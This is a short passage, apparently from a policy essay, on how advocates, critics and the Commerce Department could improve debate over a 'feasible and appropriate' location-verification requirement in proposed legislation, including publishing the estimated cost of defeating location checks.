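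Advocates who quote a company should keep its qualifiers and link to the original statement. Critics should say which design they object to and what test result would change their minds. If their main concern is lost sales or lost trust abroad, they should say so, because legislators can address those concerns with trade agreements or compensation.

If the phrase "feasible and appropriate" becomes law, Commerce could do the most to improve the debate by publishing its interpretation. It should list the techniques it considered, the attackers each one should stop and the false-alarm rate it will accept. It should also estimate what defeating the location checks at scale would cost, as the original bill required for later mechanisms. That bill called for an unclassified report with an optional classified annex, so Commerce could publish the estimated cost of an attack and keep the method secret.
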